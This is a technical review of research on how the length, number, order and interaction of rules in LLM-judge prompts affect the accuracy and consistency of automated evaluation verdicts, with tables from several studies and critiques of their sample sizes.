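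Palla and colleagues found that average accuracy across the categories rose as the policies became more complete. Some categories improved more than others, but they don't name any where accuracy fell.

A separate test held the information roughly constant and changed only the wording. A version with sections and bullet points did best, and a wordy version did worst. So extra words helped only when they added content, and otherwise hurt. The most detailed hate policy has only about 107 words, far less than the 400 to 600 tokens that OpenAI recommends for a policy, so accuracy may start to fall at lengths this experiment didn't test.

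In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared policies from different sources. They built Deep Policy Research, a program that starts from a one-sentence definition of a type of harm, searches the web, and turns what it finds into an organised list of rules. To test the rules, they had GPT-4o decide whether advertisements with text and an image complied with a company's policy. They changed only the section on the type of harm they were testing and kept the rest of the company's policy in every prompt.

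The table gives F1 scores for a single verdict per ad. F1 combines the share of flagged ads that break the rules with the share of rule-breaking ads the judge flags.

| Section in the prompt | Misrepresentative | Finance claims | Exploitative | Offensive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.714 | 0.500 | 0.793 | 0.714 | 0.680 |
| One-sentence definition | 0.701 | 0.553 | 0.839 | 0.679 | 0.693 |
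| Generated policy | 0.727 | 0.597 | 0.908 | 0.786 | 0.755 |
| Summary of the generated policy | 0.701 | 0.588 | 0.874 | 0.821 | 0.746 |
| Human-written policy | 0.740 | 0.833 | 0.920 | 0.893 | 0.847 |

Finance claims are the best evidence here that a judge can't compensate for a missing rule. The company's own section raised the score from 0.500 to 0.833, while the generated policy reached only 0.597. Wu and colleagues explain that this section depends on the company's compliance language and detailed patterns of disclaimers, which are hard to find on the open web. The sample rules they print for other types of harm are just as specific. Ads may show a coffin, but not one entering a furnace, and they may not show a famous person who died in the last six months, a limit that even a capable judge couldn't infer without the rule.

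Summarising the generated policy lowered the score by 0.9 points on average. Wu and colleagues suggest that compression removes rare qualifiers that the judge needs in borderline cases. But when they took a majority vote over ten verdicts per ad, the summary scored 0.78, slightly above the full version's 0.77.

The test sets also seem to have been very small. The scores match fractions with denominators of 77, 114, 87 and 28 almost exactly, which suggests that each type of harm had about that many ads. If so, the summary got five fewer ads right out of about 300 in the single-verdict test and four more right under majority voting, so any loss of accuracy from using it was too small to measure. The human policy's lead over no policy in finance claims would be 38 ads out of 114, which is far too large to explain by chance.

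Wu and colleagues also tested generated policies on a public set of moderation cases, with two small open-weight models as judges. Compared with the one-sentence definition, the full policy raised average F1 from 0.752 to 0.792 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.810 to 0.831 for Qwen2.5 7B. The gains came mostly from categories with less clear boundaries, such as harassment, while scores for sexual content changed by at most 0.01. Six labelled examples did worse than the definition alone, with an average F1 of 0.707 for Llama and 0.741 for Qwen.

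### When the judge already knows the standard

An early study, *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024), found much smaller benefits from detail. It used eight datasets in which people had scored texts on a total of 34 criteria, such as fluency, logical correctness and surprise. The study measured how well each model's scores correlated with the human ones in four settings.

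The first setting used no judging prompt, only perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The second used a generic prompt that asked for a quality score from 1 to 5. The third added the name of the criterion, such as "Logicality". The full rubric also defined the criterion and described each score, so that a story "full of absurd things" would get a 1.

| Judge | Generic prompt | Named criterion | Full rubric | Perplexity |
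|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 | 0.295 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 | 0.288 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 | 0.289 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 | – |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 | 0.324 |

Across the six models, naming the criterion raised the average correlation by 0.037, and the full rubric added another 0.017. GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge, gained almost nothing from the rubric's definitions. Phi-3 got worse with them, while the two smallest models improved. For Mistral, perplexity did better than any prompt.

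These averages combine very different results for different criteria. The full rubric made no difference for fluency, which models presumably understand already, but it helped with unusual criteria for creative stories. On one story dataset, correlation rose from 0.273 when the prompt only named the criterion to 0.340 when it included the full rubric. But for insightfulness, it fell from 0.444 to 0.339.

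The most striking gain was on harmlessness, where correlation with the human scores rose from 0.486 with the generic prompt to 0.749 when the prompt named the criterion and 0.928 when it included the full rubric. But perplexity, a crude measure, correlated perfectly with the human scores on harmlessness. That is hard to believe unless there were only a few texts, so these figures deserve little weight.

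Murugadoss and colleagues put only one criterion in each prompt. Their full rubric made the description of that criterion longer but added no others, so the study shows how much to write about a criterion, not how many criteria a judge can handle. The judge models it used are also long out of date.

Later researchers mostly found that some guidance helps and that further detail adds less. In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2025) had four models score 12,100 English exam essays with no rubric, a 78-word rubric and a 375-word rubric. Yoshida measured their agreement with expert scores using weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Three models did better with a rubric, but their kappas with the long and short versions were within 0.01 of each other. The fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, got steadily worse as detail increased, because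 it gave higher and higher scores.

The same details can also improve one model's scoring and worsen another's. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, added context and three graded examples to prompts for scoring argumentative essays on five qualities. GPT-4o's agreement with human graders on how the essays ranked rose for all five, by 0.05 to 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Llama 3.1 70B's agreement fell for four of them.

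Huynh and colleagues found that more complex rules tended to lower agreement, but that simplifying a prompt didn't reliably raise it. In one prompt, cutting the sample essays from at least ten to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 0.437 to 0.387.

How much a rule list helps also depends on the judge and on where the rules come from. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that checklists improved agreement with people most for small judges, in line with Murugadoss and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B and Mistral. Checklists that a model wrote without an expert's reference answer helped less than those based on one. Similarly, in *Agreement Without Alignment*, clarifying the rules without human labels didn't bring the judges' judgments closer to people's, perhaps because the new wording added no information about what people wanted.

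For some tasks, no amount of guidance seems to help. In Lin's experiment, the judges gave the six models' essays almost equal marks, whether they had no marking scheme or one with up to 26 levels. Only human markers could determine whether the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart.

### Diminishing returns to added rules

These results are compatible with the case for short lists if added rules have diminishing returns. The first relevant rules give the judge information it lacks and cover common failures. Later rules mostly repeat information it already has or cover rare cases, but each one can still interfere with the verdicts on the others.

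An invented example shows how this could produce a best length. Suppose the medical assistant gives 100 harmful answers a month. The first rule catches 40 of them, and each later rule catches half as many as the one before, so the next four catch 20, 10, 5 and 2.5. Suppose also that every rule causes three wrong verdicts elsewhere, and that all errors matter equally. Each of the first four rules prevents more errors than it causes, but the fifth doesn't. If a better model reduced the wrong verdicts per rule sixfold, from three to an average of 0.5, seven rules would be worth having. That is only three more, because each added rule catches so few harmful answers.

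Another company might have 20 kinds of failure that don't overlap, each responsible for five harmful answers a month. Each rule would catch five harmful answers and lose three to interference, the same loss as in the first example, so all 20 would be worth having. Interference may increase as the list grows, since the twentieth rule can disturb 19 others, and then the best list would be shorter. Still, people who have worked on this kind of problem will reasonably advise longer lists than people who have worked on the first kind.

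Yoshida's essays look like the first case, since 78 words gave most models nearly all the benefit of 375. The advertisements look more like the second, since the one-sentence definition raised average F1 by only 0.013 over no section, while the full human policy raised it by 0.167. The sentence mostly described what GPT-4o could have guessed, and the valuable information was in the detailed rules. Returns diminish early only if the most informative rules come first, but a list that grows by patches follows the order in which failures turned up.

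Wu and colleagues' rule-writing program also had diminishing returns. It searched the web for rules about harassment in five rounds and found more than 74% of the final list in the first. But this percentage counts distinct rules, and a rare rule from the last round could still prevent a serious error.

Few of these experiments tried enough lengths to show how performance changes as prompts grow. Palla and colleagues came closest, testing five versions of their policies, and found that performance rose with length on average, with no sign of a peak. Yoshida compared three levels of detail, enough to show that gains levelled off for three models and that performance declined steadily for the fourth. Lin also used three levels, but removed different kinds of information at each step. Murugadoss and colleagues compared three prompts of increasing detail, always for a single criterion.

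Lail compared the prompt only with and without one sentence, so the gain of 3.0 points doesn't show what adding a second or tenth sentence would do. Wu and colleagues tested five versions of each section, but the versions differ in authorship as well as length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. None of these studies tracked the verdicts on a fixed set of older rules while adding new ones, and a builder would need that measurement to find where a list becomes too long.

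## How rules in one prompt change each other's verdicts

A builder can test whether a new rule disturbs an old one by keeping the answer and the old rule fixed, changing the rest of the list, and checking whether the verdict on the old rule changes. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, an August 2026 study by researchers at Peking University and Tencent, tested four open-weight judges this way. As noted earlier, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on every rule, whether it judged the rules together or separately, in only 36% of HealthBench cases. Going from one rule to ten makes the prompt longer, moves each rule to a new position and surrounds it with other content, and any of these could change a verdict.

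### What an ideal judge would do

If the medical judge decides that an answer uses plain language, the verdict shouldn't depend on whether the list also contains a rule about drug interactions. The study turns this idea into a definition. For a conversation c, a rule r, and any two rule lists R and R′ that both contain r, an ideal judge satisfies

verdict(r | c, R) = verdict(r | c, R′)

The researchers used four tests to see how far real judges fall short of this:

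- Expansion compares the verdict on a rule in its own call with the verdict on it in the full list.
- Subsetting compares verdicts under a short list and a longer list that includes the short one.
- Reordering presents the same rules in a different order.
- Noise injection adds rules from unrelated conversations.

These tests used HealthBench and two other datasets, ResearchQA and FLASK. ResearchQA has scientific questions with up to eight rules each, and the judge scores every rule on a five-step scale. FLASK has general tasks, and the judge scores the same three skills from 1 to 5 for every task.

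Repeating an identical prompt gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time, so randomness between runs explains little of what follows. But in the main tests, the judge always output its most likely next token. If it did the same in the repeats, it would have given the same verdict every time even when another verdict was almost as likely, so the high agreement wouldn't show that its verdicts were clear-cut.

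The samples were also small. The researchers kept a tenth of each dataset for testing, which seems to leave 50 HealthBench conversations. If so, the 36% represents 18 conversations, and a different sample of 50 could easily have given 25% or 50%.

### The first few rules do most of the damage

The study also measured how much joint verdicts differ from separate ones as the list grows. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B, and its last column gives the average distance between the joint and separate scores, in steps on the five-step scale.

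| Rules in the prompt | HealthBench, agreement | ResearchQA, agreement | ResearchQA, mean deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.5% | 83.7% | 0.203 |
| 4 | 88.2% | 75.6% | 0.335 |
| 8 | 88.4% | 76.0% | 0.362 |

On HealthBench, adding a second rule to the prompt changed about one verdict in ten, and adding six more changed hardly any others. Exact match still fell from 80% to 35%, but compounding explains most of that drop. If eight independent verdicts each match 88.4% of the time, all eight will match in about 37% of cases. On ResearchQA, the deviation almost doubled, mostly between two and four rules. The eight-rule scores probably come from only 37 conversations, because every exact-match score at that length is a multiple of 1/37.

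This pattern doesn't fit a common account of why long lists fail. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* argues that every dimension added to a list creates more ways for dimensions to interfere with each other. Two rules form one pair, eight form 28, and 20 form 190. If each pair lowered agreement a little further, agreement on HealthBench should have dropped steeply between two rules and eight. The experiment stopped at ten rules, so agreement might still drop that way with 20 or 50.

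The other tests help to separate the possible causes. This table gives the share of Qwen3-32B's verdicts that changed under each one.

| Change to the prompt | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| From separate calls to one joint call | 11.3% | 28.0% | 29.9% |
| Same rules in a new order | 10.0% | 26.0% | 29.7% |
| Unrelated rules added | 10.8% | 27.4% | 30.6% |

The rows are almost identical. Shuffling the rules affects only their order, yet it changed nearly as many verdicts as adding all the other rules did. One explanation is that some of the judge's verdicts are borderline, roughly a tenth of them on HealthBench, and that almost any change to the prompt flips some of these. A five-step scale has more boundaries between scores than a yes-or-no question, which would also explain why more verdicts changed on the other two datasets.

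If so, much of what looks like interference between rules is really unstable verdicts on hard cases, and rewording an instruction might flip them too. All four tests change the rule list, so they can't rule this out. To help find out, a builder can run all three changes on one set of cases and check whether the same verdicts flip each time.

### Number of rules or length of text

In most experiments, a longer list also makes the prompt longer. Wang and Sun (2025) separated the two with a memory task in *Unable to Forget*. The model reads a stream of entries, such as "tools: hammer" and "visual art: Pollock", that repeatedly update the value of each category. It must then report the latest value for certain categories. People do well on this task.

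In one version, the stream always covered 46 categories, each with 125 or 350 updates, so the amount of text stayed nearly constant while the number of categories the model had to track changed. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time with two categories and less than 5% of the time with 46. If length had caused the errors, two categories would have been nearly as hard as 46. Wang and Sun also ran a version in which the stream grew with the number of categories, and accuracy fell in almost the same way. Across 30 open models, larger ones were more resistant to these errors, while the length of text a model could accept made no significant difference.

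Longer items did lower accuracy, which fell below 40% for every model when the values grew from one word to ten words run together. Some of that drop likely comes from compounding errors, since a model had to get all ten words right.

These results make the number of rules a more likely cause than the number of tokens, but this task differs a lot from judging. Tracking 46 categories also means giving 46 answers, so the output grew even though the input didn't. The errors were mostly outdated values of the right category, and a judge's prompt normally has no outdated versions of a rule. But if somebody has revised a rule without deleting the old wording, the results apply quite directly, since telling the models to ignore the earlier values barely helped.

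Kutomanov's word-replacement test is closer to applying a list of rules. In it, text length, the number of rules and a rule's place in the list had separate effects, though only for GPT-4o mini. The builder of a judge could easily run an equivalent test by leaving all 20 rules in the prompt and requesting verdicts on two, then five, then all 20.

### The order of the rules

The order of the rules is the cause with the clearest evidence. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight judges score stories on six criteria and news summaries on four, with all the criteria in one prompt. They changed only the order of the criteria, rotating them so that each appeared equally often in each position.

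A criterion's score depended significantly on its position in the list in 58 of the 60 combinations of six judges and ten criteria. The gap between a criterion's best and worst position averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and the dataset. The largest gap was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on the summaries. These lists had only four or six short entries, so a builder can't expect to avoid the problem by keeping the list short.

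Changing the order affected accuracy as well as consistency. Xu and colleagues compared the average of 8 or 12 scores from rotated lists with the average of the same number of scores from a fixed list. Rotation significantly raised the correlation with human scores in 6 of 12 comparisons. GPT-OSS-20B gained the most, rising from 0.201 to 0.290 on the stories, while Qwen3.5-27B gained less than 0.01 on either dataset. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

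However, averaging over orders took 12 joint calls per story, while a judge could have scored the six criteria separately in six calls.

The order of the options within a single criterion matters too. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the descriptions of the scores from 1 to 5, Gemma-3-27B picked the last option 31.4% of the time on the summaries and the first 11.5%. An unbiased judge would pick each position 20% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option. Neither an instruction to ignore the order nor more reasoning effort removed the bias, so the similar instructions in many judge prompts may be less effective than their writers hope.

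Proprietary models have the same weakness. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reordered eight criteria for scoring business ventures. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, scores shifted on all eight criteria by amounts that were statistically significant at the 5% level. The newer models were less affected, with significant shifts on five criteria for GPT-5 and four for GPT-5 mini.

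By contrast, when models write under many constraints, the order of the constraints seems to matter little. Vasileva shuffled them in every prompt and found almost no link between a constraint's position and whether the model satisfied it. Failures on different constraints were also nearly independent. This suggests that results about order in writing don't carry over to judging, probably because a judge produces its verdicts in list order, so it has already given four verdicts when it reaches the fifth rule.

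### Spillover from one rule to the next

One example of such a shift comes from a fill-in-the-blank question in FLASK. The question asks for the term for the direct attempt to manage ethical problems through specific policies, practices and programmes. The assistant answers "business ethics management" and mentions Wikipedia but cites no particular source. Qwen3-14B scores this answer on comprehension, factuality and readability.

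The judge gives scores of 3, 3 and 4 in separate calls, but 4, 2 and 4 in a joint call. Its written analyses also change. In the separate call for factuality, it writes that the concept is accurate but that the answer doesn't support it with a citation. In the joint call, it writes that the answer "does not provide any factual evidence", and its comments on comprehension become milder.

Both totals are 10, so a builder who looked only at the sum would miss the changes in individual scores. Changes rarely cancel out this exactly. On ResearchQA, Qwen3-14B's totals from joint and separate scoring matched in 25% of cases, barely more than the 23% in which every score matched. The totals still had a correlation of 0.93, so an application that only ranks ResearchQA answers by their total is much less affected than one that shows users each score. On FLASK the correlation was lower, at 0.79.

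To look for a mechanism, the researchers measured where Qwen3-14B's attention went while it wrote its analysis of each rule, averaged over ten ResearchQA cases. Attention is the process by which a language model weighs earlier text as it produces each new token. About 62% stayed on the analysis the judge was writing, and some went to its earlier analyses of other rules. When the judge analysed the second rule, for instance, nearly 17% went to its analysis of the first.

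That fits the idea that earlier verdicts influence later ones, but to prove it the researchers would have to block the attention and see whether the verdicts recovered. Xu and colleagues' results also show that written analysis can't fully explain the effect, because they forbade any explanation in their prompt for several criteria and the order still mattered. A judge that prints only numbers can still be influenced by the numbers it has already printed, or by the other rules themselves.

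Educational researchers have long known about the halo effect, in which a human rater's general impression of an essay affects its scores for specific criteria such as grammar and argument. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, call the equivalent in LLM judges "criteria entanglement", a tendency to give similar scores on different criteria. The ethics question shows a different kind of interference, because two otherwise equal scores differed in the joint call.

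*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured halo in 12 judges in a preregistered study. The judges scored 977 Portuguese exam essays, rating each on five competencies in one call. A good essay tends to be good in several ways, so some correlation between the five scores is legitimate. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to remove the effects of essay quality, judge severity and competency difficulty, and measured the remaining correlation. It averaged 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for trained human raters, a difference just large enough to meet the threshold set in advance.

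But the human raters had scored different essays, in English, on different traits. When Sunkavalli had the judges score those same English essays on the same traits, the comparison reversed:

| Residual correlation between traits | First essay set | Second essay set |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges, median | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| LLM judges, range | 0.07–0.36 | 0.27–0.58 |
| Two human raters | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

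On both sets, no judge showed more halo than the human rater who showed the most. The human figures also depend heavily on how they are calculated. When Sunkavalli analysed the same two raters without the judges, their halo scores were between 0.00 and 0.26. Sunkavalli treats the comparison with people as unresolved, and acknowledges running the matched check only after seeing the first result.

Whether the other rules cause the halo matters more to a builder, and the evidence on this is better. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score each competency in a separate call. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved, so the joint prompt was responsible for about half of the spillover. The other half remained even when the judge had only one competency to score, so rearranging the rule list will not remove it. It presumably comes from the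 judge's impression of the essay as a whole.

### Training a judge to ignore the other rules

The authors of the interference study also tried to train the problem away. Their method, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), uses the judge's own behaviour on single rules as the target, so it needs no human labels. Each training step works as follows:

1. The judge evaluates an answer against the whole list, writing an analysis and a verdict for each rule.
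2. A program splits this text into one analysis per rule. Everything else, including the verdicts and the formatting, counts as structure.
3. A second copy of the judge, the teacher, reads each analysis with only the matching rule in its prompt. At every token, it gives the probabilities it would have assigned to the next one.
4. Training moves the judge's probabilities towards the teacher's.

For the ethics question, the teacher is given only the factuality rule when it processes the phrase "does not provide any factual evidence". If it assigns "any" a low probability there, training lowers the probability that the judge assigns to "any" in the joint call too.

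The quantity that training minimises is

total loss = analysis loss + 0.4 × structure loss

The structure loss keeps the judge's output readable by comparing the judge with a teacher that has the full list of rules. Without it, the judge lost the ability to produce a structured answer within tens of steps. The teacher's weights move slowly toward the judge's, keeping 99.9% of their old values at each step. The researchers also shuffled the rules at every step and sometimes added irrelevant ones. The method changes the reasoning that leads up to the verdict, and never directly corrects a joint verdict to match a separate one.

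This table shows the exact match between joint and separate verdicts before and after training.

| Judge | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22% → 34% | 22% → 59% | 41% → 52% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% → 38% | 23% → 52% | 41% → 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% → 36% | 25% → 42% | 41% → 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% → 18% | 12% → 34% | 24% → 41% |

The gains on ResearchQA are large, and Qwen3-8B's deviation no longer grew with the number of rules, staying at about 0.08 from two rules to eight. The gains also carried over to FLASK, where Qwen3-14B, trained only on ResearchQA, agreed with its separate verdicts on 82% of scores, up from 72%. But Qwen3-32B, the most capable of these judges, gained nothing on HealthBench, which has the kind of yes-or-no checklist that builders often use.

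A simpler method made verdicts just as consistent as SARA did. The researchers pasted Qwen3-14B's separate evaluations together and fine-tuned the model to reproduce them all at once, which gave an exact match of 54% on ResearchQA, compared with 52% for SARA. They argue for SARA because it changed the judge's verdicts less. After SARA, joint verdicts agreed with the original model's joint verdicts 80.6% of the time, compared with 77.7% after the simpler method.

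After training with SARA, the share of attention that stayed on the current analysis rose from 62% to 81%. The paper presents this as confirmation of the mechanism, but the trained judge also wrote 764 tokens per ResearchQA case instead of 480. Models tend to attend to nearby text, and in a longer analysis more of that text concerns the same rule, so length could explain part of the rise. The extra tokens also cancel part of the saving that makes joint evaluation attractive.

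SARA requires access to the model's weights, so it can't help a company that can only use its judge through an API. It also helped less when Qwen3-14B reasoned at length before answering. Exact match on ResearchQA then rose only from 22% to 29%, partly because free-form reasoning is hard to split up by rule.

### Consistent verdicts can still be wrong

All of these percentages compare a judge's verdicts with other verdicts from the same judge. A judge that returned "yes" for every rule would meet the definition of an ideal judge, because its verdicts would never depend on the list of rules.

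The researchers did make one comparison with an outside reference, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on HealthBench.

| Judge | Separate verdicts | Joint verdicts | Joint verdicts after SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% | 81.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2% | 72.6% | 75.5% |

The two smallest judges agreed with GPT-4.1 more often in their joint verdicts than in their separate ones, even though the joint verdicts are supposed to be contaminated by the other rules. Training then lowered the agreement of Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts by 4.2 points, almost exactly to the level of its separate verdicts, so the paper's claim that training preserved or improved agreement with GPT-4.1 isn't true of this judge. Llama's joint verdicts after training agreed with GPT-4.1 more often than either its joint or separate verdicts had before,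 so it can't simply have copied its own separate judgments. The longer analyses may have helped.

These gaps are all fairly small, and so is the test set. GPT-4.1 is also a language model rather than a doctor, and if it judged the rules jointly, it may have shared some of the joint judges' biases. Still, the table is a good reason not to equate interference with error. For Qwen3-32B, 11% of verdicts changed but agreement with GPT-4.1 fell by only 1.5 points, so the harmful and helpful changes must have largely cancelled out.

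*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judges with human preferences in seven languages and found that a judge could write a rationale supporting its own verdict even where people disagreed with that verdict. Li and colleagues gave six judges model-written rule lists for ordinary pairs of answers, and accuracy changed by −0.25 to +3.28 points. Any entanglement those lists caused outweighed their benefit for only one judge, and only slightly.

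A judge can also be consistent because it barely uses the rule. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, using 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers from Gemma and LLaMA. They had Mistral-7B rewrite the rules to mean the opposite, so an answer that passed a rule should fail the reversed one. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of LLaMA's. When the researchers kept the rule and reversed the answer, the judge changed its verdict in 37.7% of pairs.

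Taken at face value, this result means that in most cases the judge's verdict had little to do with what the rule required, which is worse than anything in the interference study. Bagaria and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the rule's text alone, and it did better than chance. That is weaker evidence, because some rules are harder to satisfy than others. Most answers will fail a rule that demands five warnings, and a classifier can learn that even if the judge makes no mistakes.

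The reversal test is also imperfect, because a correct verdict has to flip only when the new rule is the exact negation of the old one. Suppose the original rule is that an answer recommends emergency care, and the reversed rule is that it recommends waiting at home. An answer that recommends a visit to the family doctor fails both, so a good judge should say no twice. The researchers checked the pairs by hand, but a 7-billion-parameter model wrote them, and it is unknown how many had this problem. The judge was also a small model from 2024. A builder should probably not assume that a current judge ignores most rules, but can test this in an afternoon by reversing a few rules and looking at the verdicts.

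If a rule barely affects an LLM judge's verdicts even when it is the only rule in the prompt, removing other rules from a longer list won't make the judge follow it.

### Rules that conflict

The medical company's rule against recommending a visit for minor ailments conflicts with its rule about emergency care, and neither has priority. A user reports mild chest tightness after exercise, and the assistant advises seeing a doctor today. The answer seems to satisfy the emergency rule, but it breaks the rule about minor ailments if the chest tightness counts as minor.

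More is known about how models settle such conflicts when writing than when judging. Vasileva included 444 prompts that no text could satisfy, such as one that bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". All 15 models settled these conflicts the same way. They included the required word and broke the ban on the letter. They obeyed a ban on digits rather than a requirement for numbers with a given sum, and they tended to keep natural prose rather than follow an imposed structure. So when a prompt doesn't rank its rules, the model applies its own ranking, which the builder didn't choose and may not know about.

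A judge that gives one overall score faces much the same choice, and its score may well not show how it chose, either. A judge that answers yes or no for each rule is in a better position, because it can answer "yes" to one rule and "no" to the other. Whatever combines the verdicts must then resolve the conflict. If an answer must pass every rule, an answer about chest tightness might be unable to pass.

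Some rules depend on each other without conflicting. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* warns that real lists contain rules that apply only when another condition holds, and that adding up the verdicts as if they were independent gives undeserved credit. For example, an answer that suggests no dose automatically passes the medical rule about what to ask before suggesting one, so a simple total gives it credit for a check it didn't make.

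A judge may be right to consider rules like these together. A sensible judge that saw the emergency rule would read "minor ailments" as excluding chest tightness. Under the study's definition, the resulting change in verdict would count as interference, even though the new verdict would be better. According to the interference study, related rules can sometimes supply useful context, and its method can't distinguish this from harmful interference.

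The definition of an ideal judge makes sense only if each rule is complete on its own. The company can complete its rule about minor ailments by including the exception: "The answer doesn't recommend a visit for minor ailments, and chest pain, trouble breathing and sudden weakness never count as minor." This makes the rule longer, but its verdict no longer depends on whether the judge has read the rule about emergencies.

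## Judging each rule in its own call

People who would keep all 20 rules argue that the length of the list matters only if a single call includes the whole list. If each call contains one rule, adding a twenty-first doesn't make any prompt longer.

Judging each rule in its own call keeps the rules from interfering with each other, but errors still compound over 20 verdicts. In Sunkavalli's essay experiment, about half of the spillover between scores remained when each score had its own call. A judge that never sees the other rules also loses any help they would have given it. Separate evaluation could therefore be more or less accurate than joint evaluation, and researchers who have compared the two have reached different conclusions.

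### How Autorubric applies a list

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe open-source software built around separate calls. With the medical list, it would work like this:

1. The builder gives each rule a weight, which is negative if the rule describes something an answer should avoid.
2. For each answer, the software sends 20 calls at once. Each contains the instructions, the conversation and one rule. With three judge models, it sends 60.
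3. Each call returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", with a sentence or two of explanation.
4. If several judges voted on a rule, the software combines their votes, by majority unless the builder chooses another method.
5. The software adds the weights of the rules that the answer met, subtracts any penalties, and divides by the highest possible total.

The "cannot assess" verdict could help with rules that apply only sometimes, such as the one about what to ask before suggesting a dose, because the builder can set the software to exclude a rule from the total whenever it gets that verdict. But a joint prompt could include the same verdict.

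Rao and Callison-Burch give two main reasons for separate calls. The first is that a judge that considers several qualities together may blur them into one or show a halo effect. The second is that a verdict per rule shows a builder which rules the judge applies badly. On their own set of chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 70% of the answers labelled as brief but only 14% of those labelled as verbose. A single overall score would have hidden this gap, but a joint call that returns a verdict for each rule would also have revealed it.

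They rely on earlier work for the claim that separate calls reduce blurring. Their own experiments vary the order of the answer options, the worked examples and the number of judges, but not the number of rules in a call.

### A small judge that says yes too often

The most direct evidence for separate calls comes from *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, published in September 2026. The study used two judges, the small Qwen2.5-3B and the larger GPT-OSS-20B, to check medical and scientific answers from two small models, giving eight combinations of judge, subject and answering model. It compared each verdict with the majority verdict of GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

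Joint evaluation lowered accuracy in seven of the eight settings. Qwen2.5-3B answered yes more often at every position in the list, most of all for early and middle rules. It recognised more of the rules that an answer satisfied, but it also passed more answers on rules they had broken. Its written critiques supported its verdicts less often. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

The two prompts differed in their examples as well as in the number of rules. The prompt for separate calls contains three worked examples, and the correct verdict in all three is "false". The joint prompt replaces them with a template in which two of the three sample verdicts are "true". Small models tend to copy such examples, so the template may account for some of the extra "true" verdicts. It doesn't obviously explain why verdicts on rules near the end of the list shifted less.

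The researchers also used the verdicts as a reward to train the models that wrote the answers. They trained two models with each of the two judges and tested the trained models on four sets of questions. Joint evaluation produced the better score in 6 of the 16 comparisons. If the method made no difference, joint evaluation would still win six or fewer comparisons about 23% of the time.

All six of joint evaluation's wins were by 0.6 points or less on a 100-point scale, while its largest losses were 3.9 and 2.7 points. On average, models trained on joint verdicts scored 1.2 points lower with Qwen2.5-3B as the judge and 0.4 points lower with GPT-OSS-20B.

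Ties between rewards may explain part of the loss. In this kind of training, the model writes a group of eight answers to each question and learns from the differences between their rewards, so it learns nothing when all eight rewards are equal. On science questions with Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, joint evaluation raised the share of groups with equal rewards from 4.7% to 25.3% for one model and from 2.6% to 33.8% for the other. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the share never rose by more than 3.3 points.

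The disadvantage didn't clearly carry over to a larger model. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with a judge of the same size, each method beat the other on two of the four tests.

### Five qualities and a written reason

Mikhailov and colleagues found no such advantage for separate calls, and a clear disadvantage in one setting. Their November 2026 benchmark, PRIMEAPE, has 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, a person decided which answer was more relevant, natural, truthful, safe and good overall, or called a tie. Twelve judges then did the same task in joint and separate calls, with and without writing a rationale before each verdict. They were scored by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts, which counts rare and common verdicts equally.

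With rationales, moving to separate calls lowered the average score by 3.0 points, and all twelve judges did worse. The average fell by only 0.2 points without rationales.

About half of the 3.0 points arose because rationales raised scores in joint calls, by 1.4 points on average. That increase came from three weak judges, which gained 7.0 points on average, largely because more of their replies contained a readable verdict. The other nine must have lost about half a point on average. Capable judges therefore probably lose less than 3.0 points from separate calls with rationales.

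The other half arose because rationales lowered scores in separate calls by 1.5 points. The drop was largest for truthfulness, at 4.6 points. People saw no difference in truthfulness in 72% of pairs, and judges in general called far fewer ties than people did. Rationales averaged 65 words in separate calls, about twice the 33 words in joint calls. Perhaps a judge that must write at length about truthfulness alone finds a difference that people would consider too small to matter.

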